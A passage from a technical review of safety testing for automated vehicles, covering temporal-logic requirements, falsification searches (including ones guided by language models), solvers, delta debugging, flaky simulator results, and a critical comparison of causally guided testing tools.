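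Engineers can also ask how common a condition would have to be to change their priorities. If harm grows with the square of the impact speed, the measure of severity that Warner and colleagues use, diesel spills on dry days would have to occur in about one in 350 encounters to do as much harm as rain, night and polish together. Few people could confidently estimate the true frequency of spills, but most would agree that it is far lower.

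## Producing and confirming counterexamples to a requirement

In the running example, a table of eight rows is enough to show the one failing combination. A real car meets too many conditions for such a table, and some, such as the movements of other drivers, change from moment to moment. Engineers therefore need a program that scores each simulated encounter against the requirement, and a way to search for encounters with bad scores. Any failure they find is only a candidate counterexample until they check that it could happen on a road.

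### Turning a requirement into a formula

*Signal temporal logic* (STL) is a notation for requirements about quantities that change over time. A formula combines inequalities, such as "speed is at most 120", using "and", "or", "not" and operators for time. The operator $G_{[a,b]}$ means "at every moment between $a$ and $b$ seconds", and $F_{[a,b]}$ means "at some moment between $a$ and $b$ seconds".

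In the running example, suppose the pedestrian steps out 70 metres ahead at time zero, and call the distance between the front of the car and the pedestrian the gap. The requirement becomes

$$G_{[0,10]}\,(\text{gap} > 0)$$

Ten seconds is long enough, because the slowest stop in the example takes about eight.

STL also gives the formula a number, its *robustness*, which is positive when the formula holds and negative when it fails. For the inequality gap > 0, the robustness at each moment is the gap itself. "Not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two values and "or" the larger. $G$ takes the smallest value in its time window, and $F$ takes the largest. The robustness of the whole requirement is therefore

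$$\rho = \min_{0 \le t \le 10} \text{gap}(t)$$

The gap shrinks until the car stops, so its smallest value is the one at the end, and the robustness equals the safety margin. (The simulator has to let the car drive through the pedestrian. If it halts the car on impact, every collision scores about zero, however fast the car was going.)

The choice of time window can decide the result. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) uses a simulated car that must not exceed a speed of 120 in its first 20 seconds. In one run, the car peaks at 119.6 within the window and passes 120 shortly afterwards. That run meets the requirement, with a robustness of +0.42. In another, the car reaches 120.2 at 20 seconds, so the robustness is −0.21 and the run is a counterexample.

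Similarly, a car that crept towards the pedestrian at walking pace could pass the ten-second formula and hit them in the eleventh second. The engineers could add that the car must come to rest, $F_{[0,10]}(\text{speed} < 0.1 \text{ m/s})$. But speed can't be negative, so the robustness of this new part never exceeds 0.1, and the robustness of two parts joined by "and" is the smaller of their values. Every run in which the car stopped more than 10 centimetres short would score 0.1, whether it had 3 metres to spare or 30, so a search couldn't distinguish the close calls. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this kind of problem by dividing each quantity by a typical value before comparing the results.

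A run can also satisfy a conditional requirement without ever meeting its condition. *Property-Guided Cyber-Physical Reduction and Surrogation for Safety Analysis in Robotic Vehicles* (2025) uses the requirement that a low battery in flight must lead to a parachute opening within a set time. A flight with a full battery satisfies this requirement without testing the parachute, so engineers should count how many runs met the condition.

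### Driving the margin below zero

*Falsification* is a search for inputs that make the robustness negative. Most falsification tools treat the simulator as a black box. They choose inputs, run the simulation and use the resulting robustness to choose the next inputs. Unlike the sampling methods in the previous section, they don't estimate how often failures occur.

Simulated annealing is a common algorithm for this. Suppose it is raining, and the tester can vary darkness from 0 (day) to 1 (night) and polish from 0 (ordinary) to 1 (fully polished), with detection distance and friction changing in proportion. A short search might go like this:

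| Run | Darkness | Polish | Margin (m) | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | +10.5 | Start here |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | +4.7 | Smaller margin, so move here |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | +5.6 | Larger margin, but move here anyway |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.7 | **−2.8** | Stop, with a counterexample |

In each run, the algorithm makes a random change to its current position. It always accepts a change that reduces the margin. If a change increases the margin by $\Delta$, the algorithm accepts it with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$, where $T$ is a "temperature" that falls as the search goes on. The change in run 3 increased the margin by 0.97 metres, so at a temperature of 2 metres the algorithm had a 62% chance of accepting it. If the algorithm never accepted an increase, it would get stuck at any point where every small change increases the margin, even if a failure lies elsewhere.

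Inputs that vary over time need one more step, because a search can't choose a value for every instant. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues describe the throttle by seven values spread evenly over 50 seconds and the brake by three, and interpolate between them. The search then has only ten numbers to choose, but it can't try a brief press of the brake because the brake values are 25 seconds apart.

An annealing algorithm also doesn't use the meaning of its inputs. When searching for a way to break a speed limit, it would try full brakes as readily as full throttle. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues had a language model choose the inputs instead. The model is given the previous scores, the names of the signals, their recorded values, and the moment that determined the robustness. On 14 of 21 specifications from ARCH-COMP, a competition for falsification tools, this method needed fewer simulations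 on average than the existing tools. On six, it usually found a counterexample in the first simulation.

The benchmarks are public, so the language models may have seen them in training, and full throttle is an obvious input to try. The result still suggests that knowing what the variables mean reduces the number of simulations needed. A causal model provides some of the same knowledge in a form that engineers can check. It shows which inputs have a path to the margin, and its equations suggest where to start the search.

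### Asking a solver instead

A solver looks for counterexamples by analyzing equations, without running the car. In the running example, the engineers would enter the margin equation and the allowed values of rain, night and polish, then ask for a case with a negative margin. The solver returns rain, night and polish together. If they exclude that case and ask again, the solver determines that no solution exists, which proves that the other seven combinations pass. For a model with continuous inputs, no number of black-box runs could give such a proof.

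The proof requires equations for everything relevant, including neural networks, which kept MoSAFE's derivation from going past the object detector. For many practical systems, no algorithm can decide the question.

One compromise is to generate situations with the solver and test the car in them with a simulator. *System-level simulation-based verification of Autonomous Driving Systems with the VIVAS framework* (Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta, 2025) starts with a symbolic model of three cars on a three-lane highway. The model advances in one-second steps, and the car under test stays in the middle lane. The other two can accelerate, brake and change lanes freely within the model's physical limits, as long as they avoid a collision.

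To create a scenario, VIVAS gives a *model checker*, a solver for systems that change step by step, a claim that is expected to be false. For example, the claim might be that the following never happens: one car is ahead on the left while the other is alongside on the right, and later both are directly ahead. The model checker tries to refute the claim by finding a second-by-second list of movements that produces this situation. Such a list is a counterexample to the claim about traffic. The safety requirement is checked only afterwards, when the CARLA simulator runs the scenario with actual driving software.

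Goyal and colleagues selected 144 of 4,096 possible scenarios. The model checker produced 142 of them within its limit of 1,000 seconds each, and the other two within 1,300. Each scenario was run in four kinds of weather and from three starting positions, for a total of 1,728 simulator runs for each of four driving systems. One system, Interfuser, ran into a car ahead in 253 runs. In the scenario above, it hit the car merging from the right on a rainy night, but the same manoeuvre caused no crash in the other three kinds of weather.

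The solver can systematically enumerate varied situations, including sequences of lane changes that a random search would rarely find. The simulator is still needed to find the exact weather or distance at which the car fails.

### Specifications drafted by a language model

Language models can also write the formulas. Zeng and colleagues give a model a description, such as a vehicle ahead braking hard, and it drafts an STL specification of the dangerous situation. Each clause names the road user whose movements can be changed and those that can only be observed. The car under test may respond to the other vehicle only after the danger becomes visible and a reaction delay has passed. Otherwise, the generated scenario could have the car braking before the danger is visible.

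Before anyone runs a draft, a program checks that the quantities exist, that each clause changes only a permitted road user, that the car doesn't respond too early, that the dangerous event isn't already happening in the original traffic, and that speeds and accelerations are physically possible. If the draft fails, the errors go back to the language model for up to three rounds of repair.

This check rejected 111 of 698 first drafts. Those drafts produced three valid scenarios when run without repairs and 15 after repair. Across all 698 attempts, the specifications produced 152 valid scenarios, compared with 100 when the same language models wrote program code to guide the search. But the researchers' preplanned comparison, on a subset of the attempts, found a difference small enough to be due to chance. In a separate coverage experiment, the method produced at least one valid scenario for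 11 of 16 types of crash situation, though four of those 11 had only one valid attempt each.

Most failed attempts had a formula that was well formed but wrong for the situation. In 408 of the 543 invalid attempts that reached the solver, the solver couldn't satisfy a clause about staying on the road. Typically, the formula had confined a turning or crossing vehicle to the road that the car under test was on.

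An error in the formula for a safety requirement is more serious than one in the formula for a test situation, because it can hide every failure rather than waste one test. Suppose a language model writes $F$ instead of $G$ in the pedestrian requirement. The gap then only has to be positive at some moment, which is true at time zero, when the pedestrian is 70 metres away. Every run would pass with a robustness of at least +70. The engineers can catch this error by first scoring a few recordings whose results they already know, including at least one collision.

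### Cutting a counterexample down to what matters

A counterexample found by search usually includes conditions that did not contribute to the failure. *Delta debugging*, a method by Zeller and Hildebrandt, removes parts of a failing test and keeps each removal if the test still fails.

Suppose the car fails in a test with rain, night, polish, a cyclist nearby, a parked van, a headwind, roadworks on the other side of the road and a passenger in the back seat. The engineers split the list in half and run the first four conditions alone. The car still fails, so they discard the rest. Rain and night alone give +3.4 metres and polish with the cyclist gives +39.0, so neither half of the remaining list is enough. They then remove one condition at a time:

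| Removed | Margin (m) | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Night | +5.2 | Needed |
| Rain | +24.0 | Needed |
| Polish | +3.4 | Needed |
| Cyclist | −9.8 | Not needed |

Rain, night and polish remain, and removing any one of them restores a positive margin. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) calls such a test *1-minimal*. A 1-minimal test isn't necessarily the smallest failing test. If the original test had also included a diesel spill, which makes the car fail even on a dry day, the engineers might have removed the spill first, seen the car still fail, and ended up with the same three conditions. If they had removed a different condition first, they could have ended up with the spill alone.

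The removals also have to be interventions, because replacing the rainy night with a dry night from a driving log may change the road, the traffic and the pedestrian's clothes as well.

The car fails over a whole region of conditions, and a minimal set of conditions describes only one point in it. With rain and night fixed, the engineers can find the region's edge by bisecting on friction. The car passes at a friction of 0.5 and fails at 0.3. It fails at 0.4 by 1.5 metres, passes at 0.45 by 1.2 metres, and fails at 0.425 by less than 10 centimetres. The car therefore starts to fail when friction drops to about 0.43, as the margin equation predicts.

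Reporting the region as "rainy night, friction below 0.43" is much better than reporting "polished asphalt". The earlier estimate of one failure in 540 encounters counted only fully polished roads. The car also fails on half-polished roads, where wet friction is 0.4, and if another 10% of encounters happen there, the rate rises to about one in 180. Describing regions also prevents double counting, since a hundred failures at frictions between 0.3 and 0.4 are probably one problem. The search in *Property-Guided Cyber-Physical Reduction and Surrogation for Safety Analysis in Robotic Vehicles* discards violations that are equivalent to ones it has already found.

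Delta debugging becomes harder when the same test can pass on one run and fail on the next. Engineers might remove a necessary condition because the shorter test happened to fail, or keep an irrelevant one because the shorter test happened to pass. Valle and colleagues instead ran each test repeatedly and compared the failures statistically. They tried this on an elevator system, where a test could contain a whole day of passengers, and on a small mobile robot. In every case, the shortened elevator tests reproduced the original failure more reliably than the full ones, apparently because the discarded parts had added randomness.

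### Is the failure real?

The easiest check, which needs no new runs, is whether the conditions can occur together inside the ODD. A search that sets variables separately can easily produce a combination that never occurs, such as soaking rain on a road with dry friction. In the running example, the model predicts that about 19 encounters in a log of 10,000 happen at night in rain on a polished road. If the log contains none, the model is almost certainly wrong about how often these conditions coincide, perhaps because the city resurfaces polished roads before the rainy season. Finding none in a log of 1,000 would be much weaker evidence, because that would happen about 16% of the time even if the model were right.

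The next step is to repeat the run. According to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026), Osikowicz and colleagues found that about a third of the driving scenarios they ran in CARLA could give inconsistent results. Valle and colleagues cite another study, by Amini and colleagues, in which up to 74% of automated driving tests were flaky in some configurations. The causes include rounding in the physics calculations and small differences in timing between programs.

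Searches make this problem worse because they stop at the first negative score. If randomness in the simulator gives the margin a standard deviation of about one metre, a case with a true margin of +1.5 metres will score below zero in 7% of runs. A search that tries 100 such cases is almost certain to report one as a counterexample, even though that case will pass in most reruns.

A failure can still matter even if the test passes every time it is repeated. If 20 repeats all pass, the failure rate could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence), which is far too high for a car. The engineers need to find out why the results vary. They can discount the failure if the variation comes from the simulator's timing, but if the car's own software sometimes takes longer to recognize a pedestrian, they have found a real failure that happens occasionally.

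A second simulator can expose errors in the first. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) ran the same lane-keeping software on the same 70-metre road in three simulators. The car left its lane in two of them but not in the third. Their method, MultiSim, tests the software on each road in two simulators during the search and favours roads where both show a similar failure. On average, 70% of the failures it found recurred across simulators, compared with 47% for searches that used only one simulator.

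Roughly half the failures found in a single simulator may depend on that simulator. But Sorokin and colleagues assume that a failure seen in all three simulators is a real defect, even though simulators can share a mistake. A failure seen in only one may also be real if only that simulator models the relevant physics, and a search that favours agreement between simulators could discard it.

CARLA shows how much the physics can matter. Goyal and colleagues note that its weather settings affect the camera images but not how the cars move. They also saw simulated cars brake at up to 15 m/s², which requires a friction coefficient of about 1.5, nearly twice the running example's value for dry asphalt. A car braking that hard from 50 km/h would stop 6.4 metres after the brakes engaged, instead of 12.3 metres with the running example's value.

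The last step is to replace simulated parts with real ones. *Software-in-the-loop* testing runs the real control software in a simulated world, and *hardware-in-the-loop* testing adds physical components, such as the computer or the brakes. These tests can reveal delays that the simulation left out, but they still depend on simulated friction. In the running example, the decisive test takes place on a track at night, with sprinklers, a worn surface, a soft dummy as the pedestrian, and instruments that record friction and detection distance.

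### Working out what is wrong

A confirmed failure doesn't always mean that the car is at fault. There are four main possibilities:

| What is wrong | Sign | Action |
|---|---|---|
| The system | The failure recurs under allowed conditions, the measurements match the model, and a better or slower car would have stopped | Change the car and search again |
| The requirement | No car could have met it, or the car meets it while doing something unacceptable | Rewrite the formula and rescore the old recordings |
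| An assumption | A recorded value is outside the range that the test or the ODD assumed | Enforce or monitor the assumption, or test without it |
| The model | The car's measured behaviour differs from the prediction under the same conditions | Correct the equation and redo the searches that used it |

A requirement is too strict if no car could meet it, as when the pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead. Zeng and colleagues therefore checked whether a car could avoid each danger they generated. In all 284 valid scenarios from their main comparison, a car could have avoided a collision by continuing until it could see the danger, waiting for its reaction delay, and then braking in its lane at no more than 2.0 m/s².

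A requirement can also be incomplete. TCP, another of the driving systems tested with VIVAS, hit a car ahead in only 19 of its 1,728 runs, by far the fewest of the four. But it stopped whenever another vehicle approached in the next lane, and it failed to reach its destination in 1,020 runs. The tests exposed this problem because Goyal and colleagues required the car to reach its destination as well as avoid collisions.

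VIVAS helps separate broken assumptions from ordinary failures by also checking whether the planned scenario took place. Of Interfuser's 253 crashes, only 81 happened in the situation the solver had constructed. Runs in general departed from the plan partly because the car's speed varied by up to 1 m/s, while the symbolic model assumed a constant cruising speed. The other 172 crashes are still worth investigating, but they don't show how the car performs in the planned situations, and they suggest that the symbolic model needs refining.

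Recording intermediate values during a test helps locate errors in the causal model. Suppose that on the track the car stops 1.2 metres before the dummy, but the model predicted that it would overshoot by 9.8 metres. The detection distance was 30 metres, as expected, but the measured friction was 0.45 instead of 0.3. The braking equation gives the right result for a friction of 0.45, so the error is in the prediction of friction. Either the equation for wet, polished asphalt is wrong, or the track isn't as polished as the roads.

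If the car is at fault, the engineers still have to find the responsible component. *ACAV* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that cuts an accident recording down to the relevant part and then looks for mistakes in prediction, planning and control. In one recording, which the tool cut from 17 seconds to 4, a car overtook another near an intersection because it had mispredicted the path of a third vehicle. By the time it corrected the prediction and decided to yield, it was travelling at 39 km/h and was less than 14 metres from the third vehicle.

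ACAV identified possible causes in 94% of 110 accident recordings from Apollo, an automated driving system. To test whether the causes were correct, Sun and colleagues added faults to Apollo. The tool correctly identified the causes of 96% of accidents triggered by prediction errors and 86% of those triggered by planning errors. These are good results, but the added faults were of known types. The tool also reported loss of control 103 times in the original 110 recordings, often enough that an engineer should check the simulator's tyre physics before blaming Apollo.

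The diagnosis is partly the developer's choice. In the running example, they could treat the failure as a fault in the car, which drives too fast for the conditions, or as a reason to narrow the ODD.

### The repair, and why the search starts again

Suppose the developer decides to limit the car to 40 km/h, or 11.1 m/s, whenever it is raining at night. On polished asphalt, the margin becomes

$$30 - \left(0.5 \times 11.1 + \frac{11.1^2}{2 \times 0.3 \times 9.81}\right) \approx +3.5 \text{ metres}$$

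The car now stops in time in all eight combinations. A limit of 45 km/h, which seemed sufficient under the first estimates, would have left the car 2.8 metres short of the distance it needed to stop, because the measured friction on wet, polished asphalt was lower than estimated.

The original counterexample should stay in the test suite permanently, but passing it isn't enough, because the repair shrank the failing region but didn't eliminate it. On a rainy night, the car now fails at frictions below 0.26 instead of 0.43. The passing cases with the smallest margins are now the repaired case and the rainy day on polished asphalt, where the car still drives at 50 km/h and has 5.2 metres to spare.

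The repair also adds arrows to the causal model, because the car's speed now depends on whether it recognizes rain and darkness. A faulty rain sensor can now cause a collision. If the sensor misses the rain, the car drives at 50 km/h and the margin is −9.8 metres again. None of the earlier searches varied the rain sensor, because it had no causal path to the margin.

New behaviour can bring new failures as well. A car that leaves a dry tunnel on a rainy night at 50 km/h needs time to slow down. If it brakes gently, at 1 m/s², it travels about 35 metres before it reaches 40 km/h, and it may be unable to stop for a pedestrian near the tunnel exit. A sudden speed reduction could also surprise the driver behind. The engineers therefore have to update the model, derive the test conditions again and rerun the search on the repaired car. (A later section describes an outside challenge that defeats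 this repair.)

### When no counterexample turns up

A search that finds no counterexample shows only that the requirement held in the cases it tried. If the tester drew those cases at random from realistic conditions, the number of runs without a failure gives an upper limit on the failure rate. A search that chooses each case based on earlier scores gives no such limit, even after thousands of runs.

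A search can miss failures that exist. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) used simulated annealing on formulas chosen because the search found a violation in 55% to 90% of attempts, which means a single search missed an existing counterexample 10% to 45% of the time. The search was assumed to have settled in a local minimum after 300 iterations without a lower score, so a score that has stopped improving is weak evidence of safety.

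Repeating the search from different starting points makes it more likely to find a counterexample. If each attempt has a 55% chance of success, four independent attempts will all miss only about 4% of the time. But nobody knows the success rate for a new car and a new requirement. A developer can roughly estimate it by planting a few known faults, such as a camera that loses range in the rain, and counting how many the search finds. The estimate will be too optimistic if the real faults are harder to find than the planted ones.

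A solver can also prove that a model contains no counterexample within given limits. For the repaired car, a longer detection distance or higher friction always increases the margin, so the worst case is 30 metres and a friction of 0.3. The car has 3.5 metres to spare in that case, so the model contains no counterexample within those limits. The proof doesn't cover a friction of 0.2, at which the car would fail by 7 metres. A solver that runs out of time proves nothing. Bounded model checking, the technique VIVAS uses, examines sequences only up to a certain length, so it can miss violations that occur only in longer sequences.

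Any such proof also applies only to the model. Goyal and colleagues built their symbolic model so that its cars could never collide, because they wanted it to generate avoidable situations. A solver searching that model for a crash would have correctly shown that none exists. But in CARLA, the four driving systems hit a car ahead in 722 of 6,912 runs.

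## How well causally guided testing has worked in experiments

In simulated driving, several tools that use a causal model have found more failures than the tools their developers compared them with. It is less clear that the causal model explains the difference. Few of the studies in Ma and Eisty's review used causal inference to design tests, so there is little evidence, and most experiments changed several things at once.

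*Causality-driven Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Giamattei, Guerriero and colleagues at the University of Naples, 2024) presents CART, which uses a causal model as a substitute for the simulator that takes less computation. *Risk Scenario Generation for Autonomous Driving Systems based on Causal Bayesian Networks* (2024) builds its model from accident records. *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Tang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes Causal-Fuzzer, which learns a graph from each simulated drive and uses it to choose which surrounding vehicle to alter next. *CounterScene* (Jing, Hao and colleagues, 2026) starts from recordings of safe traffic and changes the behaviour of the one vehicle that had kept the scene safe.

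| Tool | System and simulator | Source of the graph | Compared with | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CART | Pylot driving software in CARLA | Earlier simulator tests | Random testing, MOSA, FITEST, SAMOTA | 20 runs of 2 hours |
| Accident network | A neural-network driver in CARLA | 300,000 Maryland accident records, plus expert knowledge | Random testing, DriveFuzz | 5 starting scenarios |
| Causal-Fuzzer | Apollo 7.0 driving software in LGSVL | Each simulated drive | Random testing, AV-Fuzzer, DoppelTest | 2 runs of 10 hours in each of 4 road situations |
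| CounterScene | A learned traffic model and 100 recorded scenes | Part of the traffic model | VAE, STRIVE, CTG, CTG++, CCDiff | 16 attempts per scene |

### More failures in the same time

In the Naples study, running a test in the simulator took about nine minutes, while choosing one with the causal model took about seven seconds. CART therefore uses the model to compare possible changes to a test before simulating any of them. It picks one of the 16 inputs of an existing test, such as the weather or the target speed, and estimates how each possible value would affect six safety requirements. It runs only the most promising version in the simulator, adds the result to its data and relearns the model.

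SAMOTA is its closest rival. It also predicts results to avoid wasting simulator runs, but with ordinary statistical models. Both tools can start from a set of earlier tests, and Giamattei and colleagues tried two sizes. These are the average numbers of violations per two-hour run:

| Starting tests | CART | SAMOTA |
|---|---|---|
| None | not run | 9.1 |
| 39 | 11.0 | 9.5 |
| 100 | 13.7 | 8.8 |

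Random testing found 5.3. The difference between CART and SAMOTA could easily be due to chance with 39 starting tests (p = 0.82), but chance is an unlikely explanation with 100 (p = 0.0004).

The two hours don't include the 100 starting tests, which take 15 hours at nine minutes each. Those tests were random, so at the usual rate they would reveal about 39 violations. A developer with no existing tests would therefore find about 53 violations in 17 hours with CART, compared with about 45 from random testing alone. The advantage grows if the developer keeps using the model or already has tests to learn it from.

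Causal-Fuzzer is a *fuzzer*, a tool that repeatedly changes existing tests and keeps the interesting results. It divides the area within 50 metres of the car into 32 zones and records which zones contain vehicles at each moment, what the car is doing, and whether a collision occurs. It uses this record to learn a graph of how occupied zones affect the car's actions and collisions. In the next test, it is more likely to change the speed or route of vehicles that spent time in influential zones. Half the time, it makes random changes without using the graph, so that it keeps exploring.

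Tang and colleagues gave every tool the same ten hours per run. These are the averages over the four road situations, including two versions of Causal-Fuzzer with a part removed:

| Tool | Violations | Kinds of violation |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 7.5 | 5.6 |
| AV-Fuzzer | 36.4 | 6.8 |
| DoppelTest | 42.4 | 5.5 |
| Causal-Fuzzer | 98.4 | 12.9 |
| Causal-Fuzzer, keeping tests only for how dangerous they are | 71.8 | 11.0 |
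| Causal-Fuzzer, changing vehicles at random | 52.6 | 7.9 |

Causal-Fuzzer found the most violations in all four situations, by a wide margin in three of them. It also needed fewer tests to find the first violation, 32 on average compared with 72 for DoppelTest. The exception was changing lanes on a one-way road, where it needed 69 tests and random testing needed 31. Tang and colleagues explain that every vehicle there affects the car, so the graph at first gives little reason to prefer one over another. That is plausible, but the difference may also be noise, because the number of tests needed to find a rare event typically varies about as much as its average. An average of 69 from two runs therefore has a standard error of nearly 50.

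The accident network gives a smaller advantage. It finds combinations of conditions that are common in accidents, such as heavy rain on a flooded road, and infers which actions would be risky under those conditions, such as a vehicle ahead braking suddenly. It produced 89 risky scenarios from five ordinary ones, with an average of 1.2 attempts per risky scenario, compared with 2.0 for DriveFuzz, a fuzzer guided by driving quality, and 3.1 for random testing.

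Each risky scenario took 30 seconds to generate, 35 seconds less than with DriveFuzz. The reported times exclude the five hours spent building the network, so the method would save time overall only after about 510 scenarios.

### More kinds of failure

A search can report more violations by finding the same problem repeatedly. Causal-Fuzzer found 13 times as many violations as random testing, but only 2.3 times as many kinds of violation. On average, it found about eight violations of each kind, compared with 1.3 for random testing.

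The definition of a kind of violation also favours Causal-Fuzzer. Two violations count as different kinds if their learned graphs connect different zones and actions to the collision. Causal-Fuzzer keeps tests whose graphs look new, so unlike the other tools, it searches for what the researchers later counted. The bias may be modest, because the version without this feedback still found 11.0 kinds. But grouping the collisions by the software fault that caused them might give a different ranking.

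Tang and colleagues report that Causal-Fuzzer increased the diversity of violations found by 134% over the best competing tool. They were comparing it with DoppelTest, which found the most violations of the three competitors but the fewest kinds. The increase is about 90% over AV-Fuzzer, which found the most kinds of the three.

In the Naples study, finding more violations came with less variety in the tests. When Giamattei and colleagues set CART to find as many violations as possible, the tests it produced from 100 starting tests were significantly less varied than SAMOTA's. Nearly all the violations concerned two requirements, keeping a distance from other vehicles and reaching the destination in time.

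CART can instead aim to violate as many different requirements as possible. In that mode, with 100 starting tests, it violated four of the six requirements in six of its 20 runs, while SAMOTA did so in two. CART was particularly good at making the car come too close to static objects, which it did in ten runs and SAMOTA did in two. The overall difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). No tool in either mode violated the requirement about pedestrians, which could mean that Pylot is good at avoiding them or that none of the searches was good enough to find a violation.

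### Changing one vehicle's behaviour

CounterScene asks a counterfactual question about a safe recording, such as what would have happened if a merging driver had not given way. It first chooses the vehicle to change. For each vehicle that crosses the car's path, it calculates

$$\text{danger score} = \frac{\text{relative speed}}{\text{difference in arrival time} + 0.5}$$

Suppose one vehicle has a relative speed of 10 m/s and reaches the crossing point 1.5 seconds after the car. Its score is 5. Another has a relative speed of 6 m/s but arrives 0.5 seconds after the car, so its score is 6 and CounterScene chooses it. For vehicles in the same lane, a similar formula uses distance instead of arrival time.

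CounterScene then regenerates the scene with a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into realistic movements in many small steps. As it does so, it pulls the chosen vehicle towards the crossing point and reduces the difference in arrival time. The traffic model controls how everyone else responds, and apparently also drives the car itself, since Jing and colleagues don't name any separate driving software. The experiment therefore measures how well CounterScene creates dangerous traffic, and a developer would still have to run a real driving system in that traffic.

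In ten-second scenes, CounterScene produced a collision in 26% of cases, STRIVE in 17% and CCDiff in 16%. With 100 scenes, the 9-point gap between CounterScene and STRIVE has a standard error of about 6 points, so it is weak evidence on its own. A scene-by-scene comparison could be more precise, because both tools used the same scenes. Some other figures also look unstable. CCDiff's collision rate was 5% for six-second scenes, 18% for seven seconds and 9% for eight, although longer scenes should contain at least as many collisions. The full version of CounterScene has a collision rate of 26% in the main results but 32% in the table of ablations, which are experiments that remove one part of a tool to see what it contributes.

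The evidence that CounterScene's scenes stay closer to real traffic is stronger than the evidence that they produce more collisions. Its paths differed less from the recorded ones than any competitor's did at every length from one to ten seconds. This was also true on nuPlan, a second set of recordings that the researchers had not used for training. The advantage in collisions did not carry over to nuPlan. CounterScene and CCDiff both reached a collision rate of 40.2% there after seven seconds, and CounterScene was behind at three and five seconds.

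Jing and colleagues suggest that CounterScene creates near misses first, citing its high rate of hard braking. That measure is hard to trust because their formula multiplies the size of a vehicle's acceleration by the cosine of its heading. The result depends on the direction of travel, so the formula can count speeding up as hard braking in one direction and miss actual braking in the opposite direction.

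### Causal structure, or any good model?

CART's comparison with SAMOTA comes closest to comparing a causal model with an ordinary one. After training on 50 tests, CART's model predicted the overall scores of new tests with an error of about 5%, versus 15% for SAMOTA's. But SAMOTA's model was slightly better at ranking tests from most to least dangerous. A search chooses its next test mostly by ranking, so CART's more accurate scores don't obviously explain why it found more violations.

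The two tools also search differently. CART changes one input at a time and tries every value, while SAMOTA mutates tests and combines parts of different ones. SAMOTA was designed to find violations of many different requirements, but Giamattei and colleagues modified it, along with MOSA and FITEST, to count repeated violations. The modified MOSA and FITEST found fewer violations than random testing, which suggests that the change didn't suit every tool. Nobody ran CART's search with SAMOTA's model, or the reverse, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the model.

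There is also a theoretical reason to expect little from causal reasoning here. A causal graph is most useful when conditions that affect the result tend to occur together in the data. In the running example, rain and darkness often occur together in driving logs, which makes rain look more dangerous than it is. If a tester draws rain, darkness and polish independently, the graph has no such distortion to correct. CART's 100 starting tests were random in this way, so an ordinary regression on them would estimate the same quantity as the causal model.

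The causal model could still have helped by excluding inputs that don't affect the result, which is valuable with only 50 or 100 tests. Other ways of selecting inputs might do that just as well. CART's model also contains only test inputs and final results, without intermediate variables such as detection distance, which made it possible in the running example to predict the failure from four passing tests.

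A graph should help more when the data come from driving logs or from old tests chosen for another purpose. The clearest example is Clark and colleagues' Covasim experiment, which did not involve driving. Ignoring the graph in that experiment made the estimates much less accurate.

Causal-Fuzzer's ablation is stronger evidence that the graph helps. With random changes instead of guided ones, the number of violations found fell from 98.4 to 52.6. But random choice is a weak baseline. In one of the paper's examples, the graph gave a vehicle in the next lane a weight of 0.73 and one in an oncoming lane 0.04. In another, it gave the nearer of two vehicles behind the car 0.61 and the farther one 0.15. A simple rule based on distance and direction would probably rank these vehicles the same way, and Tang and colleagues didn't try one.

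Jing and colleagues did try simple rules. They kept the traffic model and the method of changing a vehicle fixed, and varied only how CounterScene chose the vehicle:

| How the vehicle was chosen | Collision rate | Average departure from the recording (m) |
|---|---|---|
| CounterScene's danger score | 11.0% | 0.72 |
| At random | 10.0% | 1.02 |
| By distance | 9.5% | 1.00 |
| By time to collision | 8.0% | 1.04 |

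The choice of vehicle changed the collision rate by only one percentage point. However, the better selection rule produced collisions with about 30% less distortion of the recorded traffic than simple rules did, which is an advantage if the aim is realistic tests.

It is unclear whether the better rule is causal. The researchers wrote the danger score's formula by hand, using speeds and arrival times from the recording. It doesn't test what would have happened if each vehicle had behaved differently. CounterScene also has a "causal interaction graph", which adjusts how strongly the traffic model links each pair of vehicles, but every version in the ablations kept it, so the ablations don't show its effect. Collisions fell most, from 11.0% to 7.5%, when CounterScene no longer narrowed the difference in arrival times. Narrowing that difference makes two vehicles reach the same place at the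 same time, which will cause collisions with or without a causal graph.

The accident network's results may partly reflect expert knowledge rather than causal structure. Its builders told the learning algorithm which arrows to include or forbid, grouped accident conditions into six common patterns, and set rules for which conditions could be combined. DriveFuzz had none of this information. A plain list of the most common accident conditions might have produced many of the same scenarios, but the paper has no ablation to test this. The same problem affects CausalAF, a 2022 generator that uses a causal graph supplied by people. If it beats a generator without the graph, the gain could come from the causal structure or just from knowing which objects matter.

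A fairly simple experiment could distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could run the same search from the same starting tests with a causal model, with an ordinary regression given the same expert knowledge, and with a causal graph whose arrows have been shuffled. If the shuffled graph did as well as the real one, the arrows wouldn't be improving the search. Repeating the experiment with driving logs as the starting data would be worthwhile, because a causal model has the most to correct there.

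The Naples study hints at what such an experiment might find. Giamattei and colleagues built the model with each of five algorithms for learning the graph, and found no significant difference in how well it predicted test results. Perhaps all five found nearly the same graph, or perhaps the details of the graph don't matter much for this kind of prediction.

### Checks on the graphs and the failures

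All the tools that learned a graph from data came with some check of the graph, but the checks were weak. Tang and colleagues examined 200 of Causal-Fuzzer's graphs. They report that the graphs matched the recorded data in statistical tests, and that the estimated effects stayed stable when they added a random variable or removed some of the data. These checks used recordings from the simulator, so they show that a graph describes the recorded drives, but not that it predicts the effect of a change.

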